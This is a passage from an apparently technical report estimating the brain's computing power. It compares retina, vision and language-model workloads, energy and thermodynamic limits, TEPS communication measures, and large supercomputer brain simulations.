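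The same concern applies to larval zebrafish. In the ZAPBench benchmark, models forecast the activity of individual neurons across the animal's brain from earlier recordings. This is a stricter test than checking whether a simulated fish swims plausibly, but a program can do well by learning statistical patterns without resembling the fish's circuits. Calcium imaging, the usual way to record so many neurons, also captures only about 1 to 30 images a second, too few to follow individual spikes. A good forecast of these recordings therefore can't show whether events lasting a millisecond matter. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that include behaviour in a simulated body and responses to deliberate interference with the brain.

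The worm *C. elegans* shows the limits of modelling a nervous system from its wiring alone. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, simulations reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but none is a complete emulation. A wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection or how each cell responds, and recordings of normal activity often can't determine these because many different combinations fit the same recordings.

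In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimates that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish will take three to eight years, and that a human emulation will take a few decades. It adds that even with far more computing power, scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

Simulating a fly brain successfully would show that researchers can work out a brain's function from its structure in at least one species, and which details the fly's behaviour depends on. If a fly model fails without neuromodulators, a human model almost certainly needs them too. But a human model may need detailed dendrites even if a fly model works without them, since many human neurons have far larger dendrites and take part in learning that goes on for decades.

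Simulating more neurons doesn't remove the question of how much biological detail to include. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes plans at Germany's Jülich Research Centre for a network with about as many neurons as the human cortex. Markus Diesmann, who leads the team, expects large networks to do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, objects that matching the brain's size doesn't make a network a simulation of the brain.

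Simulating a network of human size can reveal effects of scale, but it can't show that the level of detail is right. If the network fails to behave like a brain, the cause could be neurons that are too simple or wiring that was generated from statistics instead of copied from a person's brain. Nobody will be able to tell these causes apart until someone maps a human brain.

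## Comparisons with artificial systems that do the same work

One way of estimating the brain's computing power doesn't depend on knowing how much biological detail matters. If a machine already does the job of some part of the brain, the computation it uses is enough for that job. Scaling up from that part to the whole brain gives a figure for everything the brain does. Carlsmith calls this the functional method:

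Whole-brain FLOP/s = machine's FLOP/s for the job ÷ fraction of the brain that does the job

The fraction of the brain that does the task can be a share of its mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. If a machine needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do what 1% of the brain does, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 FLOP/s.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot builders had already written programs that do similar work.

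A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million optic nerve fibres carry its output. Each fibre signals a difference in light across space (an edge) or over time (a movement) in one patch of the image. Moravec assumes that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second

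The brain's volume is about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he takes to be 100,000 times that of the retina:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions a second

(An instruction might move or compare numbers instead of doing arithmetic, so it isn't exactly a FLOP. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.)

Moravec uses chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the speed, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

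His memory figure comes from counting synapses rather than from the retina. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the brain holds 100 terabytes. That is one byte for every instruction per second, which was also the usual ratio in computers at the time. The agreement is weak evidence, since both numbers are very rough and computers no longer have that ratio. The chip in the worked budget has 80 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Holding 100 terabytes would take 1,250 of these chips, which together would perform over 10^18 FLOP/s.

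Scaling by volume rather than by number of neurons also affects the estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by neurons and got 10^13. Anders Sandberg also preferred neurons, objecting in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) that the retina has to be flat, so its volume isn't comparable with that of other brain tissue. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. This looks like a slip, because a ratio smaller than Moravec's volume ratio gives a smaller total, 10^12 to 10^13.

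Moravec replied that one large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two small ones, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of neurons. He accepted that the retina is unusual but thought the error could be in either direction. The retina may be more efficient than most brain tissue because vision is so important, or less efficient because it has to be transparent, which may rule out better designs that are possible elsewhere.

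### Newer models of the retina

Carlsmith notes that, besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected flash hasn't come, and adapt to changing light. Recent models are therefore designed to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, which is harder than what Moravec's programs did.

Carlsmith works out the computation for two of them. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander retinal cells to natural scenes. It needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, nearly all for the early processing of the image. Many cells can share this processing. If 2,500 cells share it, each needs about 10^7 FLOP/s, and a retina of a million cells needs about 10^13. A 2017 network by Eleanor Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell,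 or 10^14 for the whole retina.

The next table shows the whole-brain estimate from each starting point. The range for volume and mass is wide partly because published weights for the retina run from 0.02 to 0.4 grams.

| Scaled up by | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the 2019 network's 10^13 | From the 2017 network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
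| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Carlsmith treats the higher figures as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his range of 10^13 to 10^17. He is unsure how many cells could share a network, and nobody has shown that networks this large are necessary. He also notes that an image classifier, which names the objects in a much larger picture, needs about as much computation as the salamander model.

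The history of single-neuron models supports his caution, since better design made those networks more than a thousand times smaller in two years. Better design could also lower the retina figures, though probably not all the way to 10^9, because predicting every spike is harder than finding edges.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex resembles the rest of the brain more than the retina does, but its function is harder to define. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category is among the program's top five guesses for about 95% of photographs, which is roughly what one person achieved on the same kind of test. The program uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

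To scale this up, Carlsmith has to guess what fraction of the visual cortex does the same thing. Besides recognising objects, the visual cortex fills in gaps in what the eye sees, learns from experience, and responds to the animal's own movements. In one study of 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. Carlsmith compares estimating this fraction to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and worries that the question may not have an answer.

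He also has to allow for the ways the classifier falls short of human vision. It takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while the optic nerve has a million fibres. People can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar photographs. His three scenarios combine guesses about both problems.

| Scenario | Share of the visual cortex doing this job | Extra computation to match people | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
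|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of the primary visual cortex alone | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

These results fall within or near the range Carlsmith got by counting spikes and synapses, but they rest on guesses so loose that almost any answer was possible. A program that also locates each object in a picture takes about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that program would raise every row of the table by the same factor, unless it also does more of the visual cortex's work, which it presumably does. Carlsmith concludes only that his range is probably not much too low.

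### Speech and translation

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made similar comparisons in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Carlsmith summarises two of them. The speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe one speaker. If the same task uses at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If a person uses 1% of the brain to do this, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s.

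As AI Impacts quotes him, Drexler concludes that machines with 10^15 FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". The estimates from his own examples are 100 to 1,000 times lower, which leaves considerable room for error in the fraction of the brain's work he assigns to each task, but less for error about whether the program and the brain are doing the same task. A transcription program only writes down the words, while a person listening to the same speech also follows the argument, notices the speaker's mood and remembers some of it the next day. If these take most of the listener's effort, the program does a much smaller fraction of the brain's work than it appears to.

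### Ten to the fourteenth as a ceiling

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes also arrives at 10^14 FLOP/s, but he starts from the brain rather than scaling up from a machine. He treats the brain's computation as an upper limit for human-level AI and adjusts Carlsmith's count downwards, because he thinks 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes a second are better guesses than the higher ends of Carlsmith's ranges. This gives at most 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events a second, and he allows one FLOP for each.

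He then argues that a well-written program would need perhaps a hundredth of that, because it could use the brain's methods without imitating its parts. Like Carlsmith, he points out that simulating a chip's transistors takes far more computation than the chip itself performs. Similarly, a nearly perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a roughly 3-megahertz game console, had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher imitations had already played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs.

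With that hundredfold saving, Byrnes's reasoning gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, so he considers 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. The saving is his guess, and nobody has written the program.

Cannell accepts that the brain has about 10^14 synaptic events a second, but he estimates that running them on a graphics card would take 10^17 FLOP/s, because the card has to process missing connections as zeros. He thinks at most a tenth of the possible connections within a patch of cortex exist, so the card would have to process 10^15 numbers 100 times a second.

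That figure assumes a simulated neuron for every real one. Byrnes rejects this assumption in his reply to another commenter, an engineer who had counted operations synapse by synapse. If the brain represents an idea by a scattered set of active neurons, a program could give the idea a serial number instead. If 100 neurons in a column of cortex work together as one unit, a programmer could write that unit directly. Cannell's objection holds for anyone who copies the brain's circuit onto today's chips. It would not hold for a machine that only has to match a person if someone found a more compact circuit that does the same work.

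### Language models and the language areas

Language is the nearest thing to a test of this. Byrnes and Cannell compared the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and assumed that a tenth of the cortex does similar work. They counted each pass through the model as 0.3 seconds of human thought, and their estimates ranged from rough equality to a tenfold advantage for GPT-3.

Some newer models change the comparison a good deal because they use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. Both divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and choose a few blocks for each token.

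People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second, so 0.3 seconds per token is also about conversational pace. The next table is based on that pace, with one multiplication and one addition per token for each weight in use. It leaves out the backward pass that Byrnes included for GPT-3, because these models don't learn while generating text. The figure for the brain's memory is based on four bytes per synapse.

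| | FLOP per 0.3 seconds | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 350 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 670 gigabytes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0 × 10^10 | 3.4 × 10^10 | 65 gigabytes |
| Tenth of the cortex, Cannell's lower figure | 3 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 40 terabytes |
| Tenth of the cortex, Byrnes's figure | 3 × 10^12 | 10^13 | 40 terabytes |

On these numbers, gpt-oss-120b uses 30 to 300 times less computation than the language areas and about 600 times less memory. Multiplying its computation by ten gives an estimate of 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, compared with 1.2 × 10^13 from GPT-3. The estimate fell by a factor of 35 in five years while the models improved. The functional method therefore measures how efficient the best available programs are, and its estimates can keep falling as those programs become more efficient.

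The newer models support Byrnes's view that a machine can do this kind of work with much less than the brain's circuit. They also support part of Cannell's view, because they save arithmetic by using only a small part of a large network at any moment, as he says the brain does. But a graphics chip can still process them efficiently because they use whole blocks of the network, which it couldn't do with the brain's scattered connections.

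Comparisons at the pace of conversation also understate how much computation the models can use, because both can write out long chains of working before they answer. If gpt-oss-120b writes 3,000 tokens on a problem that a person thinks about for a minute, it uses 3 × 10^13 FLOP, or half of what the language areas would use in that minute by Cannell's lower figure. For the same number of tokens, DeepSeek-R1 would use nearly four times as much as the language areas.

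It is also uncertain whether the models and the language areas do the same thing. Cannell points to studies in which the internal activity of language models predicts recordings from people's brains as they read or listen. Byrnes isn't convinced, and imagines scientists who know only one simple type of neural network and compare it with the visual cortex. Even if the cortex worked like a different type, they would find similar features at similar stages, because both systems deal with the same images. The match would be evidence about the task more than about how the cortex does it.

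The functional method requires only that an artificial system match part of the brain in ability. But a language model's abilities don't match those of any one brain area. It can recall far more facts than any person, and it can write computer programs, which people do using much more than their language areas. It can also make mistakes that no fluent speaker would make. Depending on which abilities count, a tenth of the cortex could be much too large or much too small a share to compare it with.

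### What is missing when the machine doesn't learn

All the machines in these comparisons finished training before they were measured, and their weights stay fixed while they run. A brain keeps learning while it works, so some of its activity may go toward learning, which the machines had already finished.

DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six FLOP per active weight per token, this took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, that averages 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 30 times Byrnes's ceiling and about 13,000 times the compute needed to run the model at the speed of speech. Cannell estimates the total training compute of the brain's language areas at 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP.

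This shows that a program can use its knowledge very efficiently even if it acquired that knowledge very inefficiently. It doesn't show that a machine needs 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to learn as people do, because the model read vastly more text than anyone could in a lifetime, and a better learning method might need far less.

The researcher David Dalrymple gave Byrnes a much higher estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, based on 10^14 synapses. He thinks each synapse may need about 1,000 FLOP/s, because the chemistry that governs learning might involve ten interacting quantities that change 100 times a second. He said his estimate would be a lot lower for a brain that only used what it had already learned.

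Some tasks don't require learning on the job. Moravec expected large computers at the factory to do the training and robots to carry copies of the result, so each robot could use a much smaller processor. Companies run language models in roughly this way today. The approach works less well in a new job, where a worker has to remember earlier mistakes. A model can keep notes and reread them, but none of the comparisons above measure whether that is an adequate substitute for learning on the job or how much computation it would take.

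### Why this says little about simulating a brain

Moravec meant his estimate of 10^14 instructions a second for programs that reproduce what groups of neurons achieve together. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The simple Izhikevich model needs about 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

The computing power needed to imitate the retina depends on how much of its behavior a system has to reproduce. Finding edges and movements takes about 10^9 instructions a second, while the networks that predict the retina's spikes need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. Even those networks reproduce only the retina's output. They contain nothing that corresponds to most of its cells, so they can't show what would happen if a disease killed one type of cell.

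The memory figures for artificial systems are an even poorer guide to what a brain simulation would need. The model gpt-oss-120b can converse and fits in 65 gigabytes, but a simulated brain would still need several hundred terabytes or more to store its synapses.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec describes a trade-off between hardware and understanding. His estimate of 10^14 assumes that programmers can find efficient replacements for groups of a few hundred neurons. Modelling every neuron would take more computation, "maybe a lot", but programmers wouldn't need to find those replacements. With a wiring diagram and good neuron models, they could run the network without understanding how it works.

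## Limits set by the brain's energy use and communication

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Some kinds of computation require a minimum amount of energy, so 20 watts limits how much of that computation a brain can do, however its neurons work. The earlier estimates all depend on judgments about what neurons do or which programs do the same work, and this limit provides a partly independent check on them.

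### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Landauer who measured how much people remember) argued that erasing information always releases heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the cell and its surroundings together to lose possible states, so the surroundings have to gain at least as many as the cell lost. They gain them by absorbing heat:

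Minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so the brain can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second

Carlsmith treats 20 watts as a high estimate of the brain's power use. Some estimates are closer to 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of the energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins, rather than signalling. Adjusting for both would lower the limit by only about a factor of three.

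### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A standard FLOP takes two numbers and produces one. Unless the computer keeps a copy of the inputs, it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, 20 watts would therefore allow about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Digital circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites a comparison of circuit designs in which the most efficient design erased 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to 10^19 FLOP/s.

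But a brain doesn't perform standard FLOPs, so the energy limit applies to FLOP/s only if a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and if one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to illustrate this. If every brick needs a pound of mortar, you can work out how many bricks are enough from the mortar used in the old bridge, but only if that bridge is brick and not steel.

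In reversible computing, a machine can do useful operations without erasing any information, because the inputs of each operation can be worked out from its output. Adding 3 and 5 to get 8 isn't reversible, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6, but keeping the 3 alongside the 8 makes it reversible. Leftover numbers accumulate in a long calculation, so the program copies out its answer and then runs backwards to clear them. Carlsmith understands the extra time and memory to be fairly modest. In principle, a machine could therefore do any amount of computation while erasing very few bits. If the brain works this way, its 20-watt power use sets no upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match it.

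Most of the experts he consulted doubted that the brain computes reversibly. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception involves throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision such as whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. But Paul Christiano noted that if evolution had access to reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thinks some processes in the brain could be close to reversible, though he sees no general sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to do.

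The heat the brain releases is better evidence that it doesn't compute reversibly. A reversible machine saves energy only if its parts lose almost none, but a single spike in the cortex releases about 6 × 10^10 kT of heat, compared with the minimum of 0.69 kT for erasing a bit. Even divided among the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses the spike reaches, that is millions of kT per synapse. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it relies on diffusion, which can't be reversed without spending energy.

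Carlsmith finds this persuasive, and thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But he notes that an argument from wasted energy hardly uses Landauer's principle, so 0.69 kT has no special importance in it. The argument could equally start from ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the brain's energy in packets of about 25 kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these packets to do the equivalent of one FLOP.

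| Assumed minimum energy per FLOP-equivalent | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8 erased bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| One ATP molecule | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten ATP molecules | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erased bits | 10^19 |

All of these are far above Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. If that estimate is right, the brain uses about 2 × 10^-14 joules for the equivalent of each FLOP, seven million times Landauer's minimum. Computers are much further from that minimum. El Capitan performs 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 29.69 megawatts, according to the 2026 list of the fastest supercomputers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. That is 1.6 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP, about 800 times the brain's estimated figure, although El Capitan's test uses 64-bit numbers and the brain probably needs far less precision.

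### What the energy limit leaves out

The limit applies to the computation a brain does, which may be much less than the computation needed to simulate its physics. For example, a sealed jar of gas at a steady temperature uses no power, but simulating every collision between its molecules would take an enormous number of FLOPs.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of the brain's small molecules would need 10^25 FLOP/s, and one that tracks every molecule 10^43. Both estimates exceed the energy limit but are therefore still compatible with it. Most of what such a model calculates might make no difference to what the brain does. If an emulation did have to follow the chemistry, the brain's 20 watts would be no reason to expect it to need less computing power than these estimates.

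Simulating a chip's transistors has the same drawback. In one attempt that Carlsmith mentions, a computer needed around a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502, a 1-megahertz processor. Nobody could have predicted this by measuring the power a real 6502 draws.

### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is much closer to the fundamental limits on energy efficiency for its size than these comparisons suggest, probably within about a factor of ten.

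He starts by arguing that a switch using only kT ln 2 would be either infinitely slow or no more reliable than a coin toss. For a bit that almost never flips by accident, he allows about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), roughly 50 times as much. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to receive the bit and pass it on. Sending one bit one millimetre would take about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or about 10 with lower voltages and error correction. Wires on real chips use about this much. His figures imply around a million kilometres of wiring in the brain, and carrying 10 bits a second along all of it would take about 1 watt.

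Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell treats each one as an analogue multiplier whose signal consists of charged particles. He calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, and that the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

If Cannell is right, the energy limit becomes much tighter. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to him, puts his estimate of the energy needed for one 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts. At that rate, 20 watts would power only about 2 × 10^16 multiplications a second, which is within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

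*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A reliable bit does need a large energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Multiplication can also be digital, and the minimum energy to multiply two 8-bit numbers is then below 0.32 electronvolts, assuming no erasures at intermediate steps. With the 512 erasures of the circuit Carlsmith cites, it would be about 10 electronvolts, still hundreds of times less than 6,000. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

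The argument over wires became the centre of a prize contest that Cannell helped to fund. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the winning arguments, including one from Steven Byrnes against the tile model. He imagines raising the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals in the wire travel so fast that the voltage rises along its whole length at practically the same time. The tiles therefore never hold different values, so no set of possible states merges into fewer, and Landauer's principle requires no energy loss. Byrnes thinks the wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance fully describe its electrical behaviour.

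Another winner, who writes as spxtr, worked through a counterexample. When a 1-watt signal enters a certain 100-metre coaxial cable, 94 milliwatts reach the other end and the remaining 906 become heat. Given the cable's thermal noise, information theory puts its maximum capacity at 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. This capacity is theoretical, and nobody could wire a brain with cables that thick, but a limit that followed from physics alone would apply to them too. spxtr thinks chip wires use as much energy as they do because of many engineering constraints.

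Cannell replied that he had meant the limits for conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He considers optical links too bulky for short distances on a chip and superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. This is a defensible engineering argument, but in making it he gives up the idea that thermodynamics itself puts the brain near its limit. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and now thinks the tile model is probably invalid. He describes himself as a layman, so the technical arguments deserve more weight than his opinion.

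Based on the evidence from the cable, the energy limit should stay near 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP/s rather than drop to 10^16. Cannell's figures are still useful for estimating a simulation's energy use, because they match what wires on today's chips use. He calculates that reading 10^15 bits of synaptic weights from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 3 kilojoules. A simulation that read them all 100 times a second would need 300 kilowatts just for this. The brain avoids this energy use by keeping each weight at the synapse that uses it and sending only spikes over long distances.

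### Counting messages instead of operations

The communication method starts from the signals between neurons. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that these are easier to measure than computation, since spikes carry nearly all the brain's long-distance messages and nobody knows how many operations a neuron performs. Communication also limits many large computers, and it uses at least a tenth of the brain's energy.

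TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. It is the unit of the Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers. In this test, a computer builds a large random network of points joined by links, or "edges". It picks 64 starting points, and from each one it follows every link outwards until it has found all the points it can reach. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and a spike crossing a synapse as following a link once:

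1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Sequoia, an American supercomputer, led the Graph500 in November 2014 with 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS. This was slightly above the low end of the brain's range and about a twenty-seventh of the high end.

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers with scores for both. For every 10^12 FLOP/s they typically managed 1.9 × 10^9 TEPS, or one followed link for about 530 FLOP. If the brain had the same balance, it would perform 0.9 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. (AI Impacts gives the ratio as 1.7 in its text, which is the mean, but calculates with the median of 1.9. The difference is negligible here.)

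Converting TEPS to FLOPS provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because the brain's TEPS figure is simply its number of synaptic events per second, which was also the starting point for counting operations. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per event for transmission, based on what synapses do, while AI Impacts in effect allows 530, based on the design of eight computers. An error in the number of synapses or the firing rate would affect both estimates equally.

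Computers have also changed since then. At the old ratio, El Capitan would reach about 3 × 10^15 TEPS, five times the top of the brain's range. But at the growth rates Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for processing speed and for links between chips, the ratio would fall by a factor of 45 over ten years, giving El Capitan about 8 × 10^13 TEPS, which is within the brain's range. Both figures are rough extrapolations, not Graph500 scores. They suggest that one of today's leading machines should at least be comparable with a brain on this measure. They also show that the conversion depends heavily on the computers used to set the ratio, since a ratio 45 times lower would raise the brain's estimated FLOP/s 45-fold even with no new evidence about brains.

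Carlsmith also reports, but hasn't checked, a similar comparison that Christiano made between the brain and a single V100 graphics processor. Assuming about 10 bits per spike, Christiano estimates that the brain moves 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. The V100 moves 3 × 10^11 bytes a second to other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. If good designs balance communication and computation, the brain should compute no faster than a V100, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s. But the brain has far more memory. At one byte per synapse, matching it takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, and the same reasoning gives 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Because the result depends so heavily on whether one compares communication or memory, the method is weak evidence about the brain's processing.

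### Is a spike like a followed link?

TEPS is a more useful measure of the communication a simulation needs. Following a link and delivering a spike both involve looking up a connection at a largely unpredictable place in memory and passing a small message to the other end. One contributor to AI Impacts' estimate expects the amount of information in each to differ by less than a factor of two. More precise timing adds little, because doubling the number of possible arrival times for a spike adds only one bit to the message.

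The brain's wiring should make some of the work easier. Its connections are more local than a random network's. Each neuron also has thousands of synapses, compared with an average of 32 links per point in the test, so a program can store all of a neuron's targets together and read them in one go.

Other differences make a simulation harder. AI Impacts notes that the largest Graph500 network had about twenty times as many points as the brain has neurons. But it had only 16 links for every point, or 3.5 × 10^13 in total, and the brain has five to nine times that total. The test's network also never changes, whereas a simulation that learns has to write new link strengths back to memory. And because the Graph500 measures total speed, a computer can hold messages back and send them in large batches, which a real-time simulation can't do for long.

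AI Impacts counts messages between neurons but not within them, so it suggests treating its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing. This seems right for point neurons. A model with many compartments per neuron would need more communication, though most of the extra messages would travel only a short distance.

Neither the brain's energy use nor its TEPS score is enough to estimate its memory. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but none for storing one, so a 20-watt brain could in principle hold any number of bits that it never erased. Physical limits on storage do exist, but they are too high to give a useful estimate. Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could hold at most about 10^31 bits. A brain with 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike a second has the same TEPS score as one with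 10^15 synapses that each receive one every ten seconds, but the second needs ten times as much memory.

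## What large brain simulations have needed in practice

The estimates so far are calculations, but since 2005 several groups have simulated networks of a billion neurons or more. Their results show how much memory these simulations used and how much slower than real time they ran.

### From 27 processors to 18,432 nodes

In October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating a network with as many neurons as a human brain. By his account, quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, it had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square plus parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. His 27 processors took 50 days to compute one second of activity. That is 4.3 million times slower than real time, so running the simulation in real time would have taken about 117 million of those processors.

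This run regenerated its wiring instead of storing 10,000 terabytes of weights. According to *large brain simulations*, an account from his institute, the human-sized network had the same anatomy as a smaller, more detailed model but lacked plasticity.

IBM's researchers kept every synapse in memory and let its strength change with learning. In *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (dmodha, 2007), Dharmendra Modha announced a network of 8 million neurons, each with 6,300 synapses, compared with about 8,000 in a real mouse. It ran ten times slower than real time on a supercomputer with about 1 terabyte of working memory. Two years later, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) simulated a network larger than a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which surveys many of these runs, lists 144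 terabytes of memory for this one and a slowdown of 643 times for each spike per second in the neurons' average firing rate. The neurons fired about 19 times a second, so the simulation ran about 12,000 times slower than real time.

Japan's K computer had 88,128 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), each with 16 gigabytes of memory. Susanne Kunkel and colleagues used most of them to simulate 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, 2,482 times slower than real time. Jun Igarashi and colleagues later simulated more than twice as many synapses on fewer nodes, and their simulation ran only 322 times slower than real time. In their model, connections depended on the distance between neurons, which probably kept more of the spikes on the same or nearby nodes. The two models differed in other ways too, so wiring may not explain all of the difference in speed.

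Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) used the same machine to simulate a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*. The model reproduced activity seen in animals during a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. It is usually reported as running 578 times slower than real time, though Lu and colleagues list 416. It had 37 times as many neurons as Kunkel's network but only half as many synapses, about 5.4 trillion, because most cells in the cerebellum have very few connections.

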